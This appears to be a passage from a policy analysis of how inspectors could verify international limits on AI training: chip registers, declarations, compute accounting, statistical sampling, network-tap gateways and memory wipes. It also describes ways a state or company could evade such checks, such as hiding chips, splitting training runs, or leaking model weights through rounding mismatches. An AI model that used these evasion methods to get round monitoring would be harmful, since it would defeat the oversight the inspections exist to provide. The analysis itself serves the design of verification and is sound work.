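The draft also requires states to place every "covered chip cluster" in a declared facility, open to inspection, within 120 days. A cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The definition also counts memory and the speed of network links, so that an owner cannot escape it by splitting a large cluster into small connected ones.

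The limit of 16 chips follows from the training limits. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with the largest cluster allowed without declaration could therefore do a training run that requires approval without getting it, but a prohibited run would be impractical. Few hobbyists own that many chips, and Scher and colleagues also expect a much lower limit to be very hard to enforce.

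Limits on compute would achieve little if better algorithms kept reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover improved methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. An international office would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

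Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities than compute. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Nobody knows how much training is dangerous either. They think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low, so they set theirs below the level at which they expected danger with 2025 algorithms, and left a margin for algorithmic progress. They describe the numbers as best guesses.

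One clause resembles the safeguards rule on diversion "for purposes unknown". Under this clause, if a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties will assume it is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove its motives.

If a certificate were based on the draft, a company that only ran existing models could qualify, but not one training a new frontier model. Frontier projects are the most likely targets of sabotage, yet their owners would have to stop the work to gain protection. The draft also depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that such models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by much. That was more than a year ago, and they warned that verification could become much harder, or even impossible, if models improved before a treaty took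 effect.

### The missing enrichment level

Inspectors can largely distinguish civilian uranium from weapons uranium by its enrichment level. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, weapons usually need about 90%, and the IAEA counts anything from 20% upward as highly enriched. AI has no equivalent measurement. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* illustrates the difference with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by their neutron emissions. A civilian AI model and a military one can look the same, and an outside inspector cannot tell from the weights or code whether a model would follow an order it was supposed to refuse. Training compute does not distinguish them either, since a tutoring model and a weapons-design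 model could both take 10^25 FLOP to train.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold may be useful even if it doesn't separate good uses from bad. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by their displacement. Tonnage is a crude measure of fighting power, but the naval powers could calculate it, and the limits led them to scrap dozens of ships. Even the 20% enrichment threshold for uranium is partly a convention, because the metal's properties don't change abruptly at that point.

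This reply is partly right. A low threshold could clear many small projects with some confidence, and that alone would shorten a rival's list of suspects. But it cannot distinguish a harmless large project from a harmful one. Baker and colleagues make a related point about technical rules in general, which is that even if inspectors can show that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, someone still has to establish that the rule addresses the original worry. Enrichment levels also keep their meaning over time, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would have to keep lowering a FLOP threshold as software improved.

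### Certifying a project and certifying a state

Even if an inspectorate could certify one project with complete confidence, a rival would still want to know what else the owner was doing, since a destabilizing project could be in another building.

One clean project proves little about whether a state has a destabilizing one elsewhere, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a rival puts the chance that the state has a destabilizing project at 20%, and the state has ten large data centers, each equally likely to house it. A perfect inspection that clears one center, chosen at random, lowers the chance only to about 18%. If the state chose the center, it would pick a clean one, and the chance would stay at 20%. The certified site could even help a secret project. Its owner could use it to run weights developed elsewhere as an ordinary customer service, which would free other chips for training.

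A rival can use a project certificate to identify which site to spare. This has some value to the site's owner and everyone who depends on its services, but only a certificate for the whole state could remove the rival's reason to strike at all.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into three tasks: confirming that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules, confirming that these uses account for everything the known data centers did, and showing that the state has no hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips large enough to matter. For a project certificate, inspectors could do the first two at one site. To certify a state, they would have to do the first two at every known site and then do the third. The IAEA has to do similar extra work to get from its narrower conclusion to its broader one.

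That last task starts from incomplete records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner.

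Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their draft requires states to find existing chips instead of relying on owners to report them. They add that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A state with two million chips could declare 95% of them, pass every inspection at the declared sites, and still have 100,000 undeclared chips, enough for the 87-day training run.

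## Declaring data centers, chips and training runs

No treaty prescribes a form for the declarations that AI inspectors would check. Existing proposals and the IAEA's practice at nuclear plants suggest that an inspected party would file one declaration for each site and another for each training run.

### What a site declaration would contain

| Entry | What inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|
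| Location and owner | Find the building and know who has to answer questions |
| Chip types and counts | Calculate the site's capacity and compare it with sales records |
| Network layout | Work out which chips can cooperate on one training run |
| Power supply and cooling | Estimate the largest number of chips the site could run |
| External connections | Judge whether the site could share a run with other sites |
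| Planned expansion | Distinguish expected building work from unexplained work |

Much of this is design information, which serves the same purposes as at a nuclear plant. Inspectors can use it to calculate capacity. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, and all later accounting starts from that figure. The plans also show where to put instruments, such as at the power feeds, outgoing fiber-optic lines and loading doors. A transformer or row of cooling units added later would stand out because it is not in the plans.

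If the owner left a hall with 5,000 chips off the drawings, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, in about six days. Inspectors would need to check the drawings by walking through the building, ideally before the racks are full and while the cabling is still easy to follow.

### When a new site should be declared

In nuclear safeguards, the timing of this information has caused a long dispute. Originally, a state normally had to supply it 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so it could legally build most of a plant in secret. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's Board changed the deadline to when a state decides to build. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. In 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain near Qom. The disclosure came before the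 old deadline but years after the new one. The IAEA maintained that a state could not drop the new rule unilaterally.

Data centers can be built very quickly, which weakens the case for the later deadline, even though an empty data center is harmless, like a nuclear plant without uranium. In 2024 the American company xAI said it had turned a disused factory in Memphis into a working cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days. A rule requiring notice 180 days before the chips arrived would have made xAI declare the site before starting work. A much shorter notice period would leave inspectors little time to study the plans and install instruments.

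Developers consider many sites and abandon some, so requiring a declaration at the decision to build would cover some data centers that are never built. It would also miss conversions, in which an owner fills an existing data center with AI chips. Two deadlines would probably work better. The owner could file an outline when it commits to a site or signs a power contract, and the full design before the first AI chips arrive. A delivery of AI chips to an undeclared address would then be an anomaly, whether the building is new or converted.

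### What a run declaration would contain

For a training run, the developer would state the purpose, the expected compute, the chips it will use and the dates. Inspectors can check these figures against one another. Training the trillion-weight model described earlier should take about 87 days on the 100,000-chip cluster. If its developer reserved the cluster for 120 days, inspectors would ask about the other 33 days, which would be enough for a further 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The explanation might be innocent, since chips fail and developers allow time for restarts.

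The declaration also has to name the model that the training run starts from. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into ten smaller ones, each continuing from where the last stopped, and keep every declared figure below a threshold. Knowing the starting models lets inspectors link the runs and add up their figures.

Developers will not want to hand over their data and code, so they could commit to them instead, usually by giving inspectors a hash of each file before the run begins. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If inspectors later have reason to examine a file, they can recalculate its hash and confirm that nobody has replaced it. The developer would also give inspectors hashes of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A hash does not prove that the chips used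 the file, so inspectors would need compute accounting to check that.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include reports on how owners use their compute, and four include an authority that approves training runs in advance.

### Counting and tagging chips

The simplest way to check a site is to compare its chips with a register, and this needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose a register of AI chips, their owners and their locations, which owners would have to update at every sale. Inspectors would visit each site and look for a random sample of the chips listed there. They think a register could be ready in less than a year. They expect the main difficulty to be political, because states would have to let foreign inspectors in.

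The IAEA's sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how many chips inspectors would have to check. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, inspectors who checked a random sample of 230 declared chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. To have the same chance if only 16 were missing, they would have to check about 13,400.

A sample drawn from the register can reveal missing chips but not extra ones, because those aren't listed. This limitation matters more in a data center than in a plutonium store, because an owner might hide undeclared chips among declared ones. Inspectors would therefore also have to pick random rack positions from the floor plan and identify whatever they found there.

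Inspectors also have to confirm that each installed chip is the one declared. Labels and serial numbers are easy to copy. American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). A better test is to have the chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a capable state with physical access to them. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device pass for the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognized previously measured chips with up to 100% accuracy.

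An accurate chip count only shows what was on site that day. If visits are too far apart, an owner could move chips out, use them elsewhere and bring them back before the next one. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring sites between visits with cameras and perimeter controls. They also suggest gathering chips into fewer buildings so that inspectors have fewer sites to watch, while companies continue to own and use the chips.

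### Sales records, power and satellite images

Factory records provide a chip total that does not come from the inspected party. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new chip from these plants through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Because this method tracks each chip, they expect it to remain feasible even if better software lets a dangerous project use fewer chips, although stealing enough chips in transit would become easier. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles, which could be large. A rival would have to accept records from factories in the other side's territory, or inspect those factories itself.

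Records help much less with chips that have already been sold. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can divert it at each sale. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have detected. A Chinese declaration that omitted all of these chips could still match the records of legal sales to China.

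Inspectors could also check a site's electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or roughly a kilowatt each, so a site with 100,000 such chips should draw about 100 megawatts when busy. A reading of 150 megawatts would need explaining. But the power each chip uses varies with its work. If inspectors could predict the site's total only to within 5%, the uncertainty would equal the power used by 5,000 chips, so they could miss a small diversion, as they could at a large plutonium plant. They could still use the capacity of the grid connection, which limits how many chips the owner could run at once without another source of power.

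Analysts can use satellite images to compare a site's construction and cooling equipment with the declared plans without entering the site, but the images cannot show which chips are inside. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes data centers from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts but possibly not for smaller ones. Using public records and images, Epoch AI identified the buildings that house 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites.

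### Checking location from a distance

Inspectors could visit less often if they could verify chips' locations remotely. In the most widely discussed method, a trusted server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away. Real networks are slower, so it is probably much closer. With several servers, inspectors can narrow down the location.

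A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. To pass off a chip in Shanghai as one in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the Malaysian server. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that new chips with strong enough protection were at least two years away. They thought a separate security processor, sealed with an existing chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, might be quicker. It would take one or two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and fit. Each side would still worry that the other had built in a hidden way to extract the key.

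The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports compulsory location checks, gives a median error of about 60 miles for such checks. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy would usually be enough to identify the country, but not to reliably distinguish two data centers in the same city. For a certificate that names a particular site, a timed reply could support an inspector's count but not replace it.

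CSET compared five kinds of check for enforcing American export controls: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Feldgoise says that only physical inspections and geolocation by timed replies were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. They recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. The study is good evidence about catching smugglers, but weaker evidence about catching a government that has its own chip engineers and a strong reason to defeat the check.

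### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already has a version of this technology in use. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, runs on the customer's servers and also reports temperature, power use and faults. By November 2026, Nvidia was requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

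On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies could then show American export-control officials where their chips are. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, but according to Voltgrid News, nobody outside the company has checked that figure. It is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide tally, which includes other makers' products. Nvidia gave no starting date. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

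The tool works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but according to Converge Digest only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support attestation, the signed proof of identity. The many older chips still in use cannot provide that proof through the tool.

Fleet Intelligence helps a government check where its country's exports have gone. A certificate would have to satisfy a rival government, and Beijing already distrusts the technology. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could act as back doors, which Nvidia denies. The timing also relies on servers that Nvidia runs. An inspectorate would need servers that both sides trust and a method that also works on Chinese-made chips.

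### What is hard to declare

When a developer rents computing power, someone else owns the chips. The cloud company can declare its building and equipment but may know little about what a customer is training, and checking where the chips are does not show who is using them. A developer could also divide a training run among several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. One answer is to require separate declarations from the cloud company and its customer, which inspectors can compare. This works only if cloud companies know who their customers are, and only two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include rules on that. Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte* describes an American rule on such rentals, in force since November 19, 2026, that is meant to stop companies from evading export controls by renting chips in third countries.

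Developers can also spread a run over sites they own, which Scher and Thiergart think might need only about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip example. If slow connections between them didn't delay the training, each site would do only about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 87 days and could pass as a separate project. A run declaration therefore has to list every site involved, and inspectors have to look for sites that exchange unusual amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting each site's outside connections to carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that joint training requires.

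Research creates the opposite difficulty, because it involves many small runs. The 100,000-chip cluster could reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about four minutes, so experiments of that size could generate about 345 reports a day. An inspectorate could instead approve a monthly budget for experiments, cap the size of each one and require the laboratory to keep logs for inspectors to sample. That would reduce the paperwork, but the inspectorate would know much less about each experiment, and a series of small experiments may lead to the better training method that a rival fears.

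A developer may stop a run after a week because the results are poor, or move its chips to a new idea. A declaration filed three months earlier would then be wrong even though nobody had cheated. One remedy would be an electronic mailbox that the developer updates daily, like those at some nuclear fuel factories. Inspectors would treat a change posted before the work began as an ordinary revision. If the developer posted the change only after inspectors had announced a visit, the inspectors would treat the earlier mismatch as an anomaly and ask for the records.

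## Accounting for what the chips did

Once inspectors have counted the chips, they can account for the chips' time with a balance similar to the one for plutonium:

chips × peak rate × time × utilization = declared workloads + verified idleness + unaccounted compute.

The left side is the computation the chips could have done. The peak rate is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. No real job reaches it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Utilization is the share of the peak that a busy chip sustains. The right side is the computation inspectors can explain, plus the remainder they can't. The United Nations brief gives the fact that compute can be measured as one reason to build verification on it, since inspectors can examine a machine's speed, memory and connections to other machines.

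Suppose 100,000 chips each have a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP a second and sustain 40% of it. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they can do

100,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

If declared jobs and confirmed idle time account for 94% of this, the other 6% is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether that is too much depends on the rule. It is above every training limit in the MIRI draft treaty. But it is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold that *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI policy, proposes for registering training runs in the United States, and below the 10^26 FLOP reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded.

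| Threshold | Rule | Time for the unexplained 6% to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval under the MIRI draft | About 70 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition under the MIRI draft | About 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Proposed US registration | About 48 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | Rescinded US order | About 16 months |

An error of 6% might be acceptable under a rule aimed only at the largest training runs, but under the MIRI limits, inspectors would have to explain all but about 1% of the month's capacity. An owner who could combine the unexplained capacity of ten such clusters would also pass 10^26 FLOP in 48 days.

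These thresholds all concern training. If the owner instead used the missing 6% to run the trillion-weight model described earlier, the model could in principle produce 1.2 million tokens a second, enough for 12,000 copies writing 100 tokens a second each.

### Utilization and idle time

Utilization is probably the easiest term to get wrong. If the owner reports 35% when the chips sustained 40%, the calculated capacity is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP too low, and the owner can hide that much computation without leaving a gap in the accounts. The peak rate can also cause errors, because many AI chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The parties would have to agree which rate applies to each job.

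Inspectors can avoid part of this problem by keeping the balance in chip-hours. The cluster has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, however efficiently the owner uses them. Inspectors then need to know how many chip-hours each declared job required, which they can estimate by rerunning part of the job on the same kind of chip. They would still need to watch for an owner who declares slow software but runs something faster.

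Idle time needs evidence as well. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company whose idle compute is 7% of its total, made up of spare chips, out-of-service equipment and new racks not yet in use. That is more than the 6% gap in the example above. Power readings would help, but they are too coarse to confirm that a small group of chips was idle.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Naci Cankaya argues that inspectors could not expose covert development just by knowing a model's total training compute or the split between training and inference. He wants evidence that identifies each piece of work.

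### Checking a declared workload

The idea of checking AI work this way for an international agreement largely goes back to Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and that developers keep records of their training runs. An inspector could take a fingerprint from a chip's log, ask which declared run produced those weights, and repeat part of the training to confirm the answer. That design depended on being able to trust the chips' logs. Several later designs record outside the chip, so they can work with equipment already in use and don't require rivals to trust the same processor.

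Cankaya's draft shows how inspectors might check a single chatbot request. The customer's question enters the data center over an optical fiber, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the fiber copies the traffic and calculates a hash of each batch of data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The owner keeps the data and writes a manifest listing the job that each series of hashes belongs to. After that, the owner cannot alter the record without detection.

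Perhaps months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. Because they pick only after receiving the hashes, the owner cannot know in advance which jobs they will check. The owner then has to produce the original data for those jobs, along with the model, software versions and settings. All of this goes into a sealed-off group of computers inside the owner's data center. The computers confirm that the data match the hash, run the declared model on the same question and compare the result with the recorded answer. If everything agrees, the report that leaves the building needs to contain little more than the hashes. For a training run, inspectors could start from one saved checkpoint, repeat the training on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

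Neither side would want to rely on the other's computers for this. Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. The sets all receive the same inputs and must agree before any result is released. In each set, a small, simple processor compares results and sends the heavy calculation to ordinary AI chips. The processor does not give those chips the owner's recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip could not pass the test by repeating it.

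An owner who cannot produce data that match a hash fails the check outright. A recomputed answer that differs from the recorded one is harder to interpret, because the owner may have lied about the model or the settings, or equipment may have malfunctioned. If the trusted computers produce different results, no result is released, and somebody has to investigate the computers.

### When honest machines disagree

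Two machines can get different answers from the same model and input, even if no one has tampered with either, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip adds up a huge number of values, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but occasionally one changes which token the model picks, which can change the rest of the answer.

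Inspectors can limit the effect of rounding differences by checking one token at a time. They feed the recorded answer back into the model and check, at each position, whether the model could plausibly have produced the next recorded token. A rounding difference then affects only one comparison rather than everything after it.

People disagree about how much cheating this allows. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the mismatch in current prototypes at about 1%. One participant inferred that an owner could generate 1% of its outputs with an undeclared model without raising suspicion. Another replied that the 1% applies to tokens, and that a different model would get far more than 1% of the tokens in an answer wrong. The reply looks correct. In a 500-token answer, an honest machine would have about five mismatches. If a substitute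 model disagreed on a fifth of the tokens, it would have about 100, and inspectors could easily tell the two apart.

A better solution would be to remove the mismatches. In a discussion of Cankaya's draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a researcher who had repeated the same calculations on different hardware said that only a narrow class of operations gave truly unpredictable results. He added that DeepSeek's V4 model runs on software that always gives the same output for the same input. Developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. Another participant, who had doubted that exact repetition was practical, agreed that it was practical for inference.

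Training is harder to check because one step of a large training run involves the whole cluster, while a chatbot request might involve only a few chips. A step that took 100,000 chips ten seconds would take 100 chips nearly three hours to repeat, even if they had enough memory. The 100 chips would also have to combine their partial results in the same order as the original cluster to get exactly the same weights.

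### How many samples are enough

Inspectors do not need to repeat much of the work. Suppose a fraction f of the declared work is false and inspectors check n pieces at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on honest work, so the chance that at least one lands on false work is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the work is false, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of finding some of it. If 0.1% is false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The total amount of work hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a cluster that handles a billion requests needs about as many checks as one that handles a million.

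In the 100,000-chip example, 1% of a month's capacity is about 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a prohibited run. A few hundred checks a month could therefore catch a violation that a 6% error would hide. An owner who falsified only 0.1% of the work would have a 26% chance of being caught in a month with 300 checks, and a 97% chance over a year at that rate. Cankaya thinks this favors the inspectors, because a state that cheats has to escape detection every time.

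The formula assumes that the owner cannot predict or influence the choice of samples. It also assumes that a check always recognizes false work, which may not be true because of the numerical mismatches. Finally, it assumes that the pieces are of equal size. If one false training job used 1% of the compute but appeared as one record among 10,000, then 300 checks of random records would find it only 3% of the time. Inspectors can correct for this by sampling records in proportion to the compute used.

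False alarms limit how many checks are useful. If one honest record in a thousand failed because of a fault, inspectors who made 300 checks a month would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm each month. Cankaya regards this as a serious problem because a cheater could blame every failed check on a malfunction, and a rival that took every malfunction for cheating would soon wreck the agreement. He wants long testing beforehand to establish which faults are normal.

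Sampling individual records also does little to catch an owner who describes each job truthfully but splits a large one into pieces below a threshold. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many jobs. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist develop a method for doing this with information that cloud companies could realistically collect, and they are fairly optimistic that such splitting can be detected.

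The most important assumption is that the false work is in the records, because sampling cannot find a job that the owner never recorded.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

One way to make the records complete is to put recording equipment on every cable between the data center and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design for a gateway that does this. If every byte that leaves is hashed, the owner can later be required to explain any of it, and it becomes difficult to get the product of undeclared work, such as a new set of weights, out of the building.

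An owner might try to hide signals in parts of a message that nobody normally reads, or in the timing of messages. The gateway overwrites those parts with random numbers and sends messages on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, the owner and the inspectors each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

The design uses optical splitters to send a copy of the outgoing light to each party, so it does not require a processor that both sides trust. The owner can recalculate every hash to confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else, and the inspectors can confirm that the owner's equipment has not altered the hashes on the way. In their simplest form, the splitters are two glass fibers fused together. Both sides can examine them under a microscope, which is far easier than proving that a modern chip contains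 no hidden circuits.

Hashes do not always hide the data they are computed from. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if the data center sent a separate hash for each token, the inspectors could hash every possible token in advance and use the results to read the customer's answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens at a time or computing each hash over many messages.

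By one estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce up to 200 million tokens a second. A year of that output, including the formatting around each token, would fill about 1,260 petabytes. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, which is estimated to be less than 1% of the cost of a data center that size. The storage estimate is deliberately high, since the owner could compress the data and leave out most of the formatting.

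Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues report only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. The full cluster would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They have good reasons to think that proper hardware could handle the full rate. Commercial taps already run at 10 to 400 gigabits a second, the German stock exchange uses dozens of them to record trading, and other researchers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at 100 gigabits a second. But no one has combined these parts in one device or had experts try to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team.

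The largest remaining weakness comes from the numerical mismatches. If inspectors tolerate small differences in a model's output, the owner can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the whole cluster answers requests at full speed and that the owner controls every answer. Software that produces exactly repeatable outputs would largely remove this weakness.

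Even a perfect gateway would control only what leaves the building. An owner could do secret work inside and send out a very short result, such as which of two training methods had performed better. In AI research, that might be the most valuable result of all, and according to the paper, trying to block every bit of information is probably futile. The design also relies on the building having no other connection to the outside, which depends on physical protection.

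### Prototypes and a timetable

Inspectors therefore also need some evidence from inside the cluster. One option is to fill a machine's memory with random data they supply, then request pieces of it from unpredictable positions, with a strict time limit for each response. If the machine returns the correct data in time on every request, its memory has no room for anything else, including a hidden model. Inspectors could use this to confirm that chips declared idle are empty, or to clear a cluster between jobs.

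The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing this on Nvidia's H200 chips. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports the first experiments and estimates how long the procedure would take on Nvidia's newer GB200 system. Wiping everything would take about 24 hours, because disks are slow to write to. Wiping everything except the disks would take about 43 minutes. Done monthly, the full wipe would take 3% of the machine's time and the shorter one 0.1%. The shorter wipe may be quick enough to use routinely, but a model could still be kept on the disks, and neither wipe shows what the machine does afterwards.

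Amodo is also studying whether taps could work on the very fast links between chips inside a cluster. Cankaya considers this important because the answer determines how closely inspectors could follow a training run. For inference, they could draw a boundary around a few hundred chips and record the modest traffic that crosses it. Training may need a boundary around the entire cluster, or taps that can keep up with the internal links.

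Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, plans to test complete systems. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first setup with two servers of eight H100 chips each, which would have to support three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. An independent team would try to defeat the system, and Lucid would not see the team's test plan in advance. The results would be public even if the system failed. This is a sensible way to test the technology, since a government that wanted to cheat could practice on its own copy of the equipment. But 16 chips are far fewer than 100,000, and Lucid has described only a plan, with no results so far.

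*Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, gives the most detailed estimate of how long this might take. It rated rules on data center computations as not verifiable at the time, but verifiable after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere it says "a few years". In one of its schemes, data centers would install verification devices that do one checking task and little else. The parties would also set up a data center that both had inspected, where they could run checks on confidential data without revealing the data to each other. Cankaya divides the work in a similar way but keeps the checking inside the owner's building, so that confidential data never leave it.

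The Oxford estimate's conclusion is more persuasive because its assumptions are pessimistic. It assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that rules may have to cover even secret military uses. But it is still a forecast of what an effort would achieve if governments made one, and by late 2026 the published work consisted mostly of designs, simulations and small experiments. As an indication of the field's size, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. They discussed subjects including recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. Cankaya would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they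 became practical.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

An audit of a company's own records needs less new technology. Dean and Larsen published a proposal for one in November 2026. They want to slow AI development by moving compute from research on more capable models to other uses, and to let outsiders confirm that the company has done so. In their example, the restrictions cut the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research from 66% to 20% and raise the share used to serve customers to 51%.

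The company would first log every job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the dates and the person or program responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code and data, and it would link each job to any others it started. The company would then count all its chips in a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work.

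Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the resulting shares, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. An auditor would check the disclosure. The company would choose these projects at random in proportion to their compute, so the sampling formula applies. If a tenth of the compute reported outside the capabilities category were really used for capabilities research, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 projects was capabilities research. If the true figure were a hundredth, the chance would be only 26%. A reader would still have to recognize from the description that the project was capabilities research.

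Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown. A company that publishes its figures voluntarily has little reason to falsify them, but it has a strong reason once the figures limit its research. They worry most about capabilities work that the company has labeled as something else, and about work on computers outside its own accounts. Both can happen without anyone lying outright, since employees who want to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in ways that help them meet it. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees might deceive the executives.

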